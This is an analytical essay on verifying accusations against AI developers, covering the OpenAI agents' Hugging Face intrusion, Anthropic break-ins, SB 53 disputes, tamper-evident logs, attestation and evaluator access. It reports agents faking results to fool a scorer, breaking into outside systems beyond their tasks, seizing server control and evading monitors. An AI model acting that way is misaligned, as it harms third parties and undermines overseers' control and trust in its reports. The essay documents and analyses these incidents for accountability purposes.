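An investigator who relies on the accused for records has to check whether any are missing. At first the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of intrusion. A set chosen that way will contain too many attackers and too few agents that stayed out. On the last visit they got a broader set, covering agents that had used the board. They then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well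 over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts had parts missing, so the researchers estimated that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of that activity.

Tracing messages in this way is a good check, because a developer that held back many transcripts would leave messages that could not be traced to any transcript. It would not catch a developer that removed both an agent's transcript and its messages, since the copy of the board also came from OpenAI. The researchers saw no sign of such removals.

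OpenAI had said in its July announcement that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test, but the researchers concluded that they did so mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct answer for any task, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. As the researchers understood it, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by simply submitting their answers.

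The agents wrote down their reasoning as they worked, without being asked to explain themselves, which makes it better evidence than a chatbot's later confession. Their conduct also fits that reasoning, because they kept attacking after they had the answers, which they had no need to do if they only wanted the answers. The weak point is how the researchers analyzed the material. There was far too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, says the AI analysis's main fault was being "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

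Neither report suggests that anyone at OpenAI ordered the attack. The researchers found that the instructions told agents to use only the flaw named in each task. However, ExploitGym estimates that about 30–40% of the target programs could not be beaten using only that flaw, and the agents with impossible tasks did most of the searching for ways to cheat. By the definition used in earlier sections, this was an error by OpenAI and not sabotage, though a victim must make much the same repairs in either case.

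OpenAI limited the researchers' inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. This left out the agents' misconduct during training in May and their later takeover of parts of OpenAI's own systems. The researchers could not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, how it had responded or how the behaviour had arisen in training. They could not question the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

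Even the logs were not fully reliable. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained results that agents had faked while testing ways to fool the scorer. All the fakes that the researchers found were small and obvious, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. This weakens an assumption behind most of these disputes, that access to the logs is enough to establish what happened.

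OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public. The researchers were allowed to say if it had removed something important, even if they could not describe it, and they reported that, apart from the redactions they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told the newspaper that the inquiry had covered "arguably not even the most important parts", and that the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more. The public therefore has good evidence of who broke into Hugging Face and fairly good evidence of why, but must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account to judge whether the company should have stopped the break-in.

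### Late discovery and late disclosure

A developer can disclose a failure late because it didn't notice the failure, or because it noticed and said nothing. Telling these apart requires four dates: when the failure happened, when the developer knew, when it told the victim and when the public learned. A dash in the table marks a date that is unclear.

| Incident in 2026 | Happened | Developer knew | Victim told | Public learned | What prompted disclosure |
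|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from the victim, 21 July from OpenAI | The victim's announcement and an internal alert |
| OpenAI: message boards during training | From May | In part, about 26 May | — | 5 August | The Hugging Face investigation |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June | — | 10 September | Late September | OpenAI's own report |
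| Anthropic: three break-ins | From April | By 30 July | — | 30 July | A search of its own transcripts |
| Anthropic: fourth break-in | January | August | — | By 9 September | Gathering records for METR |
| Meta: smaller incident | — | — | — | By early September | Meta's own report |
| Google | — | — | — | — | A press report, which Google then confirmed |

In the Hugging Face case, nearly all the delay came before discovery. OpenAI discovered its own part in the intrusion a week after it ended, then told the victim the same day and the public the next. Most of the delay in Anthropic's fourth break-in also came before discovery, which took about seven months, with roughly a month or less afterwards. Delays like these are evidence of poor monitoring but only weak evidence of concealment, although a company can choose not to look very hard.

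The message boards reflect less well on OpenAI. Agents began leaving each other notes on an internal server on 12 May. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team had seen some of this activity, and some forbidden internet access, by about 26 May. The public heard about it ten weeks later, on 5 August, when OpenAI's staff gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Some of the agents had also used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the July break-in, and it isn't clear when anyone at the company first noticed the credential use.

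More warnings followed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, investigators found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, reported the security flaw to the software's maker and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

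OpenAI says the significance of the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. That may well be true, since a team can understand an alert that its managers never hear about. When OpenAI "knew" therefore depends on whose knowledge counts. An accuser will choose the day the first engineer saw the alert, and the company will prefer the day its executives heard about it. Internal tickets and messages would show who received the warning, but outsiders have not seen them.

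The dates known so far don't show whether OpenAI concealed the Medicare incident or discovered it late. OpenAI's agents probed a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the government learned of it 84 days later. OpenAI's staff may have recognised the incident on 19 June and withheld it for almost all of that time, or they may have found it on 9 September while searching old records and reported it promptly. Critics who call the 84 days a cover-up are assuming that staff recognised the incident early.

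Some delay in publication is reasonable, because a developer may need to confirm what happened and fix the vulnerability before describing it. The developer needs a much stronger reason to delay telling the victim, who has credentials to replace and systems to check.

### The charge over GPT-5.3-Codex

In the Hugging Face case, the companies eventually agreed on the main facts. A second accusation remains disputed. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own rules required, and therefore of breaking California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). That law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

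The disputed text is in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous their abilities could be. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity at launch, a step OpenAI described as a precaution. The Midas Project read the framework to mean that a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require safeguards against misalignment, that is, against a model that deceives its developers, undermines safety research or hides its abilities.

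OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model had both a High rating and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the opinion of its own experts. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law.

The two readings need different evidence. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI's published documents are nearly enough to show a violation, because OpenAI doesn't dispute the rating or claim to have applied the safeguards. If OpenAI's reading is right, the case depends on how autonomous the model was, and OpenAI holds most of the test results on that. Outside researchers could test the released model themselves, so even this part could be verified, though it hasn't been.

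OpenAI's position has a weakness apart from the wording. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change, so a company that noticed the ambiguity before the launch could have corrected the text first. A framework does little to restrain a company that interprets it only when a product is ready to ship. However, OpenAI stated its interpretation openly in the model's system card, so the Midas Project was accusing it of breaking a promise, not of hiding a failure. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents running for days can do real harm, but it doesn't settle the dispute because those agents used later models.

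The state does not seem to have published any finding afterward. The attorney general's office said that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. It would say this whether or not it was building a case, so the answer is almost no evidence either way.

### How hidden failures come out

Victims are the most convincing source, because they have their own records and don't need the developer's permission to speak. But they can only report failures that reach them and that they detect. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it ran software that connected weak warning signs, and a smaller company might have missed it. A failure that stays inside the developer has no outside victim, so Hugging Face could not have discovered that agents had taken over parts of OpenAI's research systems.

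This affects what a developer gains by confessing. Suppose that disclosing a failure costs it D, that hiding the failure costs E if somebody exposes it, and that q is the chance of exposure. On a purely selfish calculation, it discloses when

q > D / E

If a developer loses 10 units by disclosing a failure and 40 if others expose it, it will disclose only when the chance of exposure is above 25%. After 20 July, OpenAI's chance of exposure was far above any such threshold, because Hugging Face already had the name of OpenAI's server. Its quick admission is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a failure that nobody else could trace. The May message boards are better evidence, and they took ten weeks to become public.

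Insiders can see these untraceable failures. Some OpenAI staff knew in May about some of the agents' misconduct, and any of them could in principle have alerted a regulator or a reporter. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers. An insider's account is strongest when it includes details others can check, such as the date of an alert or the name of a test, because the company then has to confirm them, deny them or visibly avoid the question.

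Journalists often depend on those insiders, but they also put pressure on developers. Google, for example, confirmed its incident after a press report. Such a confirmation is strong evidence that the event happened, because it goes against the company's interest, but it may cover only what the reporter already knew. Reporters can also point to gaps in an official account, as Forlini did with the missing instructions.

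Regulators can demand records that journalists can't, and by September 2026 federal officials had begun to ask AI companies questions. But officials have to know about a failure before they can ask about it. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, told the newspaper that he believed the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, "because reporting these types of incidents is still voluntary". That is broadly right at the federal level, though SB 53 requires developers to report some critical incidents to California. The law defines those incidents narrowly. For example, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury.

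Developers supplied most of the entries in the table. Their reports contain details that nobody else could provide, but the developers choose what to include. An outsider with access can find things the developer has missed. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood researchers working inside OpenAI that summer found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of agent actions from the company's monitors. But the public learned of it only on 22 October, in a broad summary, and the researchers had not verified the repairs.

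### What silence proves

When a developer has reported no incidents, outsiders cannot tell whether it had none, failed to notice them, or noticed them and kept quiet.

Suppose 60% of developers have had a serious incident in the past year. Half of those developers discover the incident, and half of those that discover it disclose it, so 75% of developers with an incident stay silent, as do all developers without one. A developer's silence then lowers the probability that it had an incident from 60% to about 53%. If affected developers discovered 90% of incidents and disclosed 95% of those, silence would lower the probability to about 18%. A clean record is useful evidence only when the developer searches carefully and has to report what it finds.

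A developer's silence isn't a sign of guilt either. Economists have a well-known argument that silence should signal guilt, at least when a company can prove what it knows. If the public assumes the worst of every silent company, those with the mildest failures will disclose to set themselves apart, then those with the next mildest, until only the worst are still silent. The argument fails for AI developers because the public can't tell a company that is hiding something from one that never looked. Outsiders rarely know how many transcripts a company has searched or what it was searching for.

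There is some evidence that the publicized cases are a small part of the total. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Not all of these were comparable to the break-in at Hugging Face, but they make it likely that the developers missing from the headlines have had incidents too.

### Why candour can look worse

Suppose two developers each have ten incidents in a year. One searches its records thoroughly, finds eight and publishes them all. The other rarely looks, finds two and publishes one. Anyone who judges the developers by their published incidents will conclude that the first is eight times as dangerous, even though its models are just as safe and its monitoring is much better.

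Anthropic took this risk when it searched its old test transcripts for break-ins and published what it found. A company that never searched would have had nothing to announce. The Midas Project's charge against OpenAI also relied on what the developer had disclosed. The group could quote OpenAI's framework against it because the framework was fairly specific, and it knew about the High rating because OpenAI had published it. A developer with a vaguer framework would have been harder to catch, although it might not have been safer.

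Developers still don't deserve leniency for the failures they disclose. OpenAI's frankness afterwards, for example, did not undo the intrusion that Hugging Face suffered. But counts of disclosed failures are nearly meaningless for comparing companies without knowing how many records each company searched, over what period and with what method.

Two separate searches can also give a rough estimate of what both have missed. If the searches are independent,

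total incidents ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

Suppose a developer's own search finds eight incidents and an outside team finds six, with four on both lists. The estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4, or 12. The two lists contain ten different incidents, so about two remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same kind of incident, which is likely when they use the same AI model to read the logs.

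Fear of punishing openness can also influence outside investigators. In a footnote to their report, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. Readers therefore have a reason to trust the report's findings more than its tone, since the researchers had an incentive to leave out harsher criticism of OpenAI even if it was deserved.

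## Records and investigators that both sides could accept

OpenAI and Hugging Face agreed on who had broken into Hugging Face because their records matched. In most of the other disputes, one side holds the only logs, and by the time the dispute starts it may have deleted them or have a reason to alter them. Engineers can solve much of this problem, but only if they start before anyone makes an accusation. Both sides also have to trust whoever reads the records.

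### A log that its keeper can't quietly rewrite

A tamper-evident log exposes changes to its records but doesn't prevent them. It relies on hashes, the cryptographic fingerprints described earlier, which change if a file is edited even slightly. Each entry includes the hash of the one before it, so every hash depends on all the earlier entries.

In a toy version, each hash is the last two digits of 7 times the sum of the entry and the previous hash, starting from 0. The entries 12, 30 and 5 then give the hashes 84, 98 and 21. If someone later changes the 30 to 31, the last two hashes become 05 and 70, and anyone who wrote down 21 at the time can see that the log has changed. This version has only 100 possible hashes, so a forger could quickly find other entries that also end in 21. A standard real hash has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find a match.

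The keeper of the log could still change an entry and recalculate every hash after it, so someone else has to hold a recent hash. A developer might send its latest hash to a regulator and a few large customers every hour. The hash reveals nothing about the entries, as long as each entry includes random characters so that outsiders can't guess short ones. The accused can then keep the logs itself, because it can no longer revise them unnoticed.

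A chained log also helps when a developer deletes old transcripts for privacy. If the developer deletes the text after 30 days but keeps the hashes, a customer who saved a copy can still prove that it is genuine.

However, the log is only as reliable as its entries. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked results in their own transcripts, and a chain of hashes would have preserved the fake results unchanged. An event that a developer never records leaves no gap in the chain. In a case like ByteDance's, a good log could establish whether someone altered the training code, which account did it and how many hours of computing were wasted.

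### A signed receipt for every answer

Customers could get their own evidence if providers issued a signed receipt with each answer. The provider would sign with a secret key, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. Each receipt would contain the time, the model version, the settings, and hashes of the request, the answer and any hidden instructions. It would also state whether the provider had limited the model's abilities for that request.

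A receipt like this would prove that the provider gave a particular answer and show what the provider declared about it. This would prevent the provider from later denying the answer and the customer from inventing one. In the Keeper dispute, Kozloski chose which of Claude's messages to publish. Numbered and chained receipts would have let readers see how many messages he left out, although not what they contained.

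A provider could sign a false receipt. If Anthropic had issued receipts for Fable 5 in June and marked the secretly limited answers as unlimited, customers would have had no way of knowing the receipts were false. But each false receipt would be a specific lie that a leaked configuration file or a former employee could expose. Under the refutation formula used earlier, receipts make lying less attractive because they raise both the chance of refutation and the penalty.

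A receipt can establish what answer the customer received and which company supplied it. It provides very little evidence of harm, because the customer still has to show what damage a bad answer caused.

### Making the machine vouch for the model

Attestation replaces part of the provider's word with a statement signed by the hardware. A typical version has four steps:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
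2. As the machine loads its software and the model's weights, it calculates hashes of them.
3. The customer sends a random number, and the chip signs this number together with the hashes, so that the operator can't reuse an old reply.
4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the version it expected.

Anthropic could publish the hash of a Claude model without publishing its weights. Customers could then compare it with the hash reported by the provider's chip to confirm that the provider was running the advertised model and not a cheaper one. They would not need statistical tests, which can miss partial substitutions. The check has to cover everything between the customer and the model. If a filter on another server rewrites the request first, the chip's report will still be correct, but it will not show that the model received a different request.

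Attestation identifies a model but doesn't measure its quality. Fable 5.2 would pass attestation despite its training limit, because the limit is in the weights that Anthropic advertises. A "poisoned" model of the kind the Pentagon's lawyers feared would also pass if it was poisoned before anyone took the first hash.

The customer also has to trust the chip and whoever has physical access to it. In October 2025, academic researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which used physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. A provider accused of cheating has physical access to its own servers. Attestation therefore protects well against a careless provider or a dishonest employee without access to the machines, but less well against a determined company. It also would not reassure a government that suspects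 the chip's manufacturer. China's internet regulator, for example, would be very unlikely to accept Nvidia's signature as proof that Nvidia's chips contain no backdoor.

### Proving what went into the training

Whether an accusation of distillation is true depends on what data the developer trained its model on. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) introduced the idea of a "Proof-of-Training-Data", a procedure that lets a developer convince a checker that particular data produced particular model weights.

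Their work built on an earlier method called proof of learning, which *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) applies to a public data trust. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training and records which data it used between them. The checker loads a checkpoint, repeats the training on the stated data and sees whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The checker can't require an exact match because of the same rounding differences that make a model's answers vary. A dishonest developer may therefore be able to hide a small change within the tolerance.

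Repeating every interval would mean repeating the whole training, which can be very expensive, so the checker repeats a random sample. Suppose the checker repeats 50 out of 1,000 intervals. If the developer secretly used a rival's answers in 100 of the 1,000, the checker has a better than 99% chance of repeating at least one of those. If the developer planted a backdoor in a single interval, the chance of repeating it is only 5%. The method is therefore much better at detecting large-scale copying than a backdoor planted in very few intervals.

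Choi and colleagues added two checks. First, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that fixes the "random" choices in training, so that it can't later search for choices that make a false history work. The second check relies on a model briefly doing unusually well on data it has just seen. If the model's loss on a batch it supposedly just trained on is no lower than on similar data it has never seen, the developer probably didn't use that batch. Choi and colleagues reported that their procedures caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all known attacks on proof of learning.

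The checker still needs access to the weights and data, which developers are reluctant to hand over. A developer could publish only hashes during training and later let the checker's program examine the files on a sealed machine that reports "match" or "no match". Attestation would show both sides that the machine had run the agreed program. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl and colleagues built a small, similar system that ran standard tests on one of Meta's Llama models while keeping the model and the test questions confidential. Testing a finished model takes far less computing than checking months of training. Cryptographers can also prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs, but doing so for all of a frontier model's training is still impractical.

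Even a perfect proof of the training data would not fully settle DeepSeek's dispute with OpenAI. It could confirm that DeepSeek trained R1's base model on the web pages it declared, but it could not show whether the answers from OpenAI's models on those pages came from unrelated users or from DeepSeek's own accounts. DeepSeek would also have needed to save the records for such a proof during training.

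| Record | What happened | Who did it | How much harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained log | Yes, for events that the log captured | The account or machine, but not always the person | Partly, if it includes job records |
| Signed answer | What the provider sent and declared | The provider | No |
| Attestation | Which software and weights ran | No | No |
| Proof of training data | Whether the declared data produced the weights | The developer, but not whoever collected the data | No |

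None of these records establishes intent. A log may show when a manager approved a limit, but to learn why, investigators have to read messages and interview the people involved.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. No evaluator seems to have had deeper access to a leading laboratory. The inquiry wasn't about sabotage, but a developer's account of its own progress, like an accusation of sabotage, is hard for outsiders to check.

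In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it received, which included test scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, internal surveys, code statistics and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews and withheld a few items METR had asked for.

METR compared how fast Anthropic's models were improving before and after October 2025, using Anthropic's own index of test scores. It put the recent rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, it judged that the rate of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno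 a la IA* (2026), METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it called that figure very uncertain.

An outsider's judgement was useful because Anthropic's own staff reported much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

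METR also contradicted its host, Anthropic, concluding that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have published either criticism. METR relies on donations and accepts free use of companies' models, including OpenAI's, but no fee.

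Readers can't check how METR reached its conclusions, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its general conclusions and say which depended on the redacted material. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made it "harder for others to check METR’s work". He said publishing what drove the speedup would have revealed commercial secrets and given other developers a roadmap for going faster.

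That reason is plausible, but it could also be given for withholding evidence that embarrassed Anthropic. A second reader, such as a congressional committee, could check by privately comparing the full report with the public version. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. METR's underlying evidence has not yet been verified, but a review like this could verify it.

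### Evaluators who are already inside

An investigator who arrives after a dispute has begun depends on whatever records survive. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company all the time, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, cited unnamed sources who said both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

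Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". McCandlish said this was separate from the inquiry into research speed. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

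METR's team still couldn't settle many of the disputes in earlier sections, because it isn't allowed to see customer data. It could look for a company policy of sabotaging AI researchers, but it couldn't check what happened in Schirano's sessions. Anthropic could fix this by letting customers consent to a search of their records.

Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier for now. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company they evaluate. SecureBio's current terms don't meet the first condition. Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, may not meet the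 second, because its owner, Accenture, has a business partnership with Anthropic.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they don't provide the employee-level access Altman promised. Apollo Research, for example, has a six-person team at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule guards against rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over employee testimony, which investigators most need when asking about intent. However, Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

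Employees also have to feel safe talking to evaluators. OpenAI fired three people in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them said they believed they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees may become more cautious either way.

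In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that some material will go unexamined. He is right about a general audit, but six people could still investigate one well-defined accusation well, especially if they could use a tamper-evident log to identify which records to request.

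### Auditors, and who should pay them

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and can end the arrangements. In the pilot covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies could leave without METR telling anyone, so readers could not have known if one had withdrawn to hide bad results. METR acknowledged that it hadn't designed the pilot for robust accountability.

A law can make checking compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of large AI developers. In California, SB 813, as proposed in 2025, would let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, though a developer could still choose the most lenient body. California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let people report auditors' misconduct.

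Audits are best suited to accusations that a developer broke a written rule, such as the Midas Project's accusation about GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor with access to OpenAI's autonomy tests could have said whether the model crossed the threshold, although OpenAI and the Midas Project would still have disagreed about what the framework meant. A routine audit is much less likely to catch a provider weakening the answers it gives to a few customers, unless the law requires the auditor to look for it.

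The best evidence on who should pay investigators comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013). Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

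AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund, with a regulator choosing the auditor. This would be harder to run than in Gujarat. A second inspector can easily remeasure a chimney, but few people are qualified to audit a frontier laboratory, and many of them have worked for one. Tests of AI models are also less dependable than chimney measurements. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the settings in which researchers tested a model.

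### What the court wanted from xAI

Courts, unlike evaluators, can order people to testify and hand over records. Elon Musk's xAI tried to use that power when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. It alleged that eight former employees had taken source code for its chatbot Grok and other confidential information when they left to join OpenAI. According to *XAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI* (Tishler, 2025), federal law required xAI to show that it had trade secrets, that it had taken reasonable steps to protect them, and that someone had acquired, disclosed or used them by improper means. xAI's amended complaint described the secrets in more detail and attached the employees' confidentiality agreements.

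Judge Rita Lin, who later ruled for Anthropic in the California case against the Pentagon, dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. Even if employees had taken files, xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged them to or that they used the secrets in their new jobs.

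The judge dismissed xAI's revised case on 15 June, by which time it centred on an engineer named Xuechen Li. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* reports that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced him to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI can't bring these claims again unless an appeals court reverses the ruling.

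At this stage a judge asks whether the alleged facts would add up to a valid claim if they were true. Lin therefore found only that xAI had given too little reason to think that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets, not that OpenAI never received them. The best evidence would be in OpenAI's files, which a plaintiff usually can't count on seeing until its complaint survives this stage. This threshold can defeat an honest accuser whose rival hid the evidence well. But without it, any company could see a competitor's source code just by accusing it of theft.

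Courts could reduce that danger by appointing a neutral expert to compare hashes of both companies' files, which would reveal exact copies without showing either side the other's code. If someone had rewritten the code or rebuilt it from memory, the hashes wouldn't match, and the expert would have to read both companies' code.

### When the parties are hostile states

No court can make both the United States and China hand over their records. Axios reported that in September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Neither government appears to have described using the channel.

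It could still be useful for accusations caused by confusion. If an AI agent from one country breaks into a hospital in the other country, a quick message saying "this was an accident, and here are the server addresses" might prevent retaliation. But the receiving government would have to judge whether the message was true, and neither side can make the other answer.

| Investigator | Access | Independence | Speed | Confidentiality | Power to compel |
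|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Deep, with some exclusions | Takes no fee, but depends on Anthropic for access | 11 weeks for the research inquiry | Anthropic can redact | None |
| Auditor under a law | As the law requires | Depends on who appoints and pays | Slow if audits follow a fixed timetable | Good, if the law protects secrets | Only what the law provides |
| Court | Wide, once a claim survives | High | Nine months for xAI, without a decision on what happened | Judges can seal evidence | Strong within the country |
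| US–China channel | Whatever each side sends | None | Potentially hours | High | None |

To check each other's claims, hostile states would need records that neither can fake alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways states could confirm that each was following agreed rules on large AI projects. One uses security features built into AI chips, two attach separate monitoring devices to the chips, and the other three rely on people, including whistleblowers.

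Combining verification methods makes cheating much harder. If three independent methods would each miss a violation 30% of the time, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The benefit shrinks if one trick can defeat several methods at once, as when two monitoring devices contain the same faulty part. Two states could design the devices together and each take apart a random sample, so that neither has to trust the other's factory. Baker and colleagues caution that some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against serious attempts to cheat.

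These methods are meant for projects that use thousands of advanced chips, so they might one day help check what data a large Chinese or American model was trained on. They would have done little to settle Anthropic's accusation against GTG-1002, whose operators needed only accounts on someone else's model. To help investigate that accusation, Anthropic could send its indicators through the incident channel, and Chinese investigators could look up who had rented the servers, though they would have little reason to report a link to the Ministry of State Security.

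## What accusations do to trust, regulation and relations between states

Defenders argue that public accusations force the accused to reveal what it was hiding and deter others from hiding such things. Critics answer that accusations spread distrust, and that officials then base rules on unproven claims.

The defenders' one good example of disclosure is Anthropic's promise, within days of the first complaints, to make the hidden limits in Fable 5 visible. But the critics had found those limits in Anthropic's own system card, so they changed a policy without uncovering a secret. The Chinese developers accused of distillation have revealed much less. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that original changes to its Kimi K3 model's architecture had improved the model. An outsider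 would need Moonshot's training records to check that.

Public accusations don't seem to have deterred distillation either. Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of it in February, and its totals for both companies were far higher that summer, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

Blocking the requests seems to have worked better. A Reuters report in The Business Times cites unnamed people who say that American safeguards helped delay the next flagship model of Z.AI (also called Zhipu) and slowed Moonshot, which turned to Google's and Meta's models instead. These people seem to have inside knowledge of the accused companies, so their account is more independent than Anthropic's own claim that its safeguards work. A developer can also install safeguards without publicly accusing anyone.

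### Rules that rest on an accusation

A government measure can follow an accusation without resulting from it. The link is clearest when officials cite the accusation as their reason, as the White House did in a memo on 23 April 2026. In it, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) calls the memo the first major American response to the companies' complaints. Kratsios promised to share information with developers and to "explore" ways of holding offenders accountable, but imposed no penalty.

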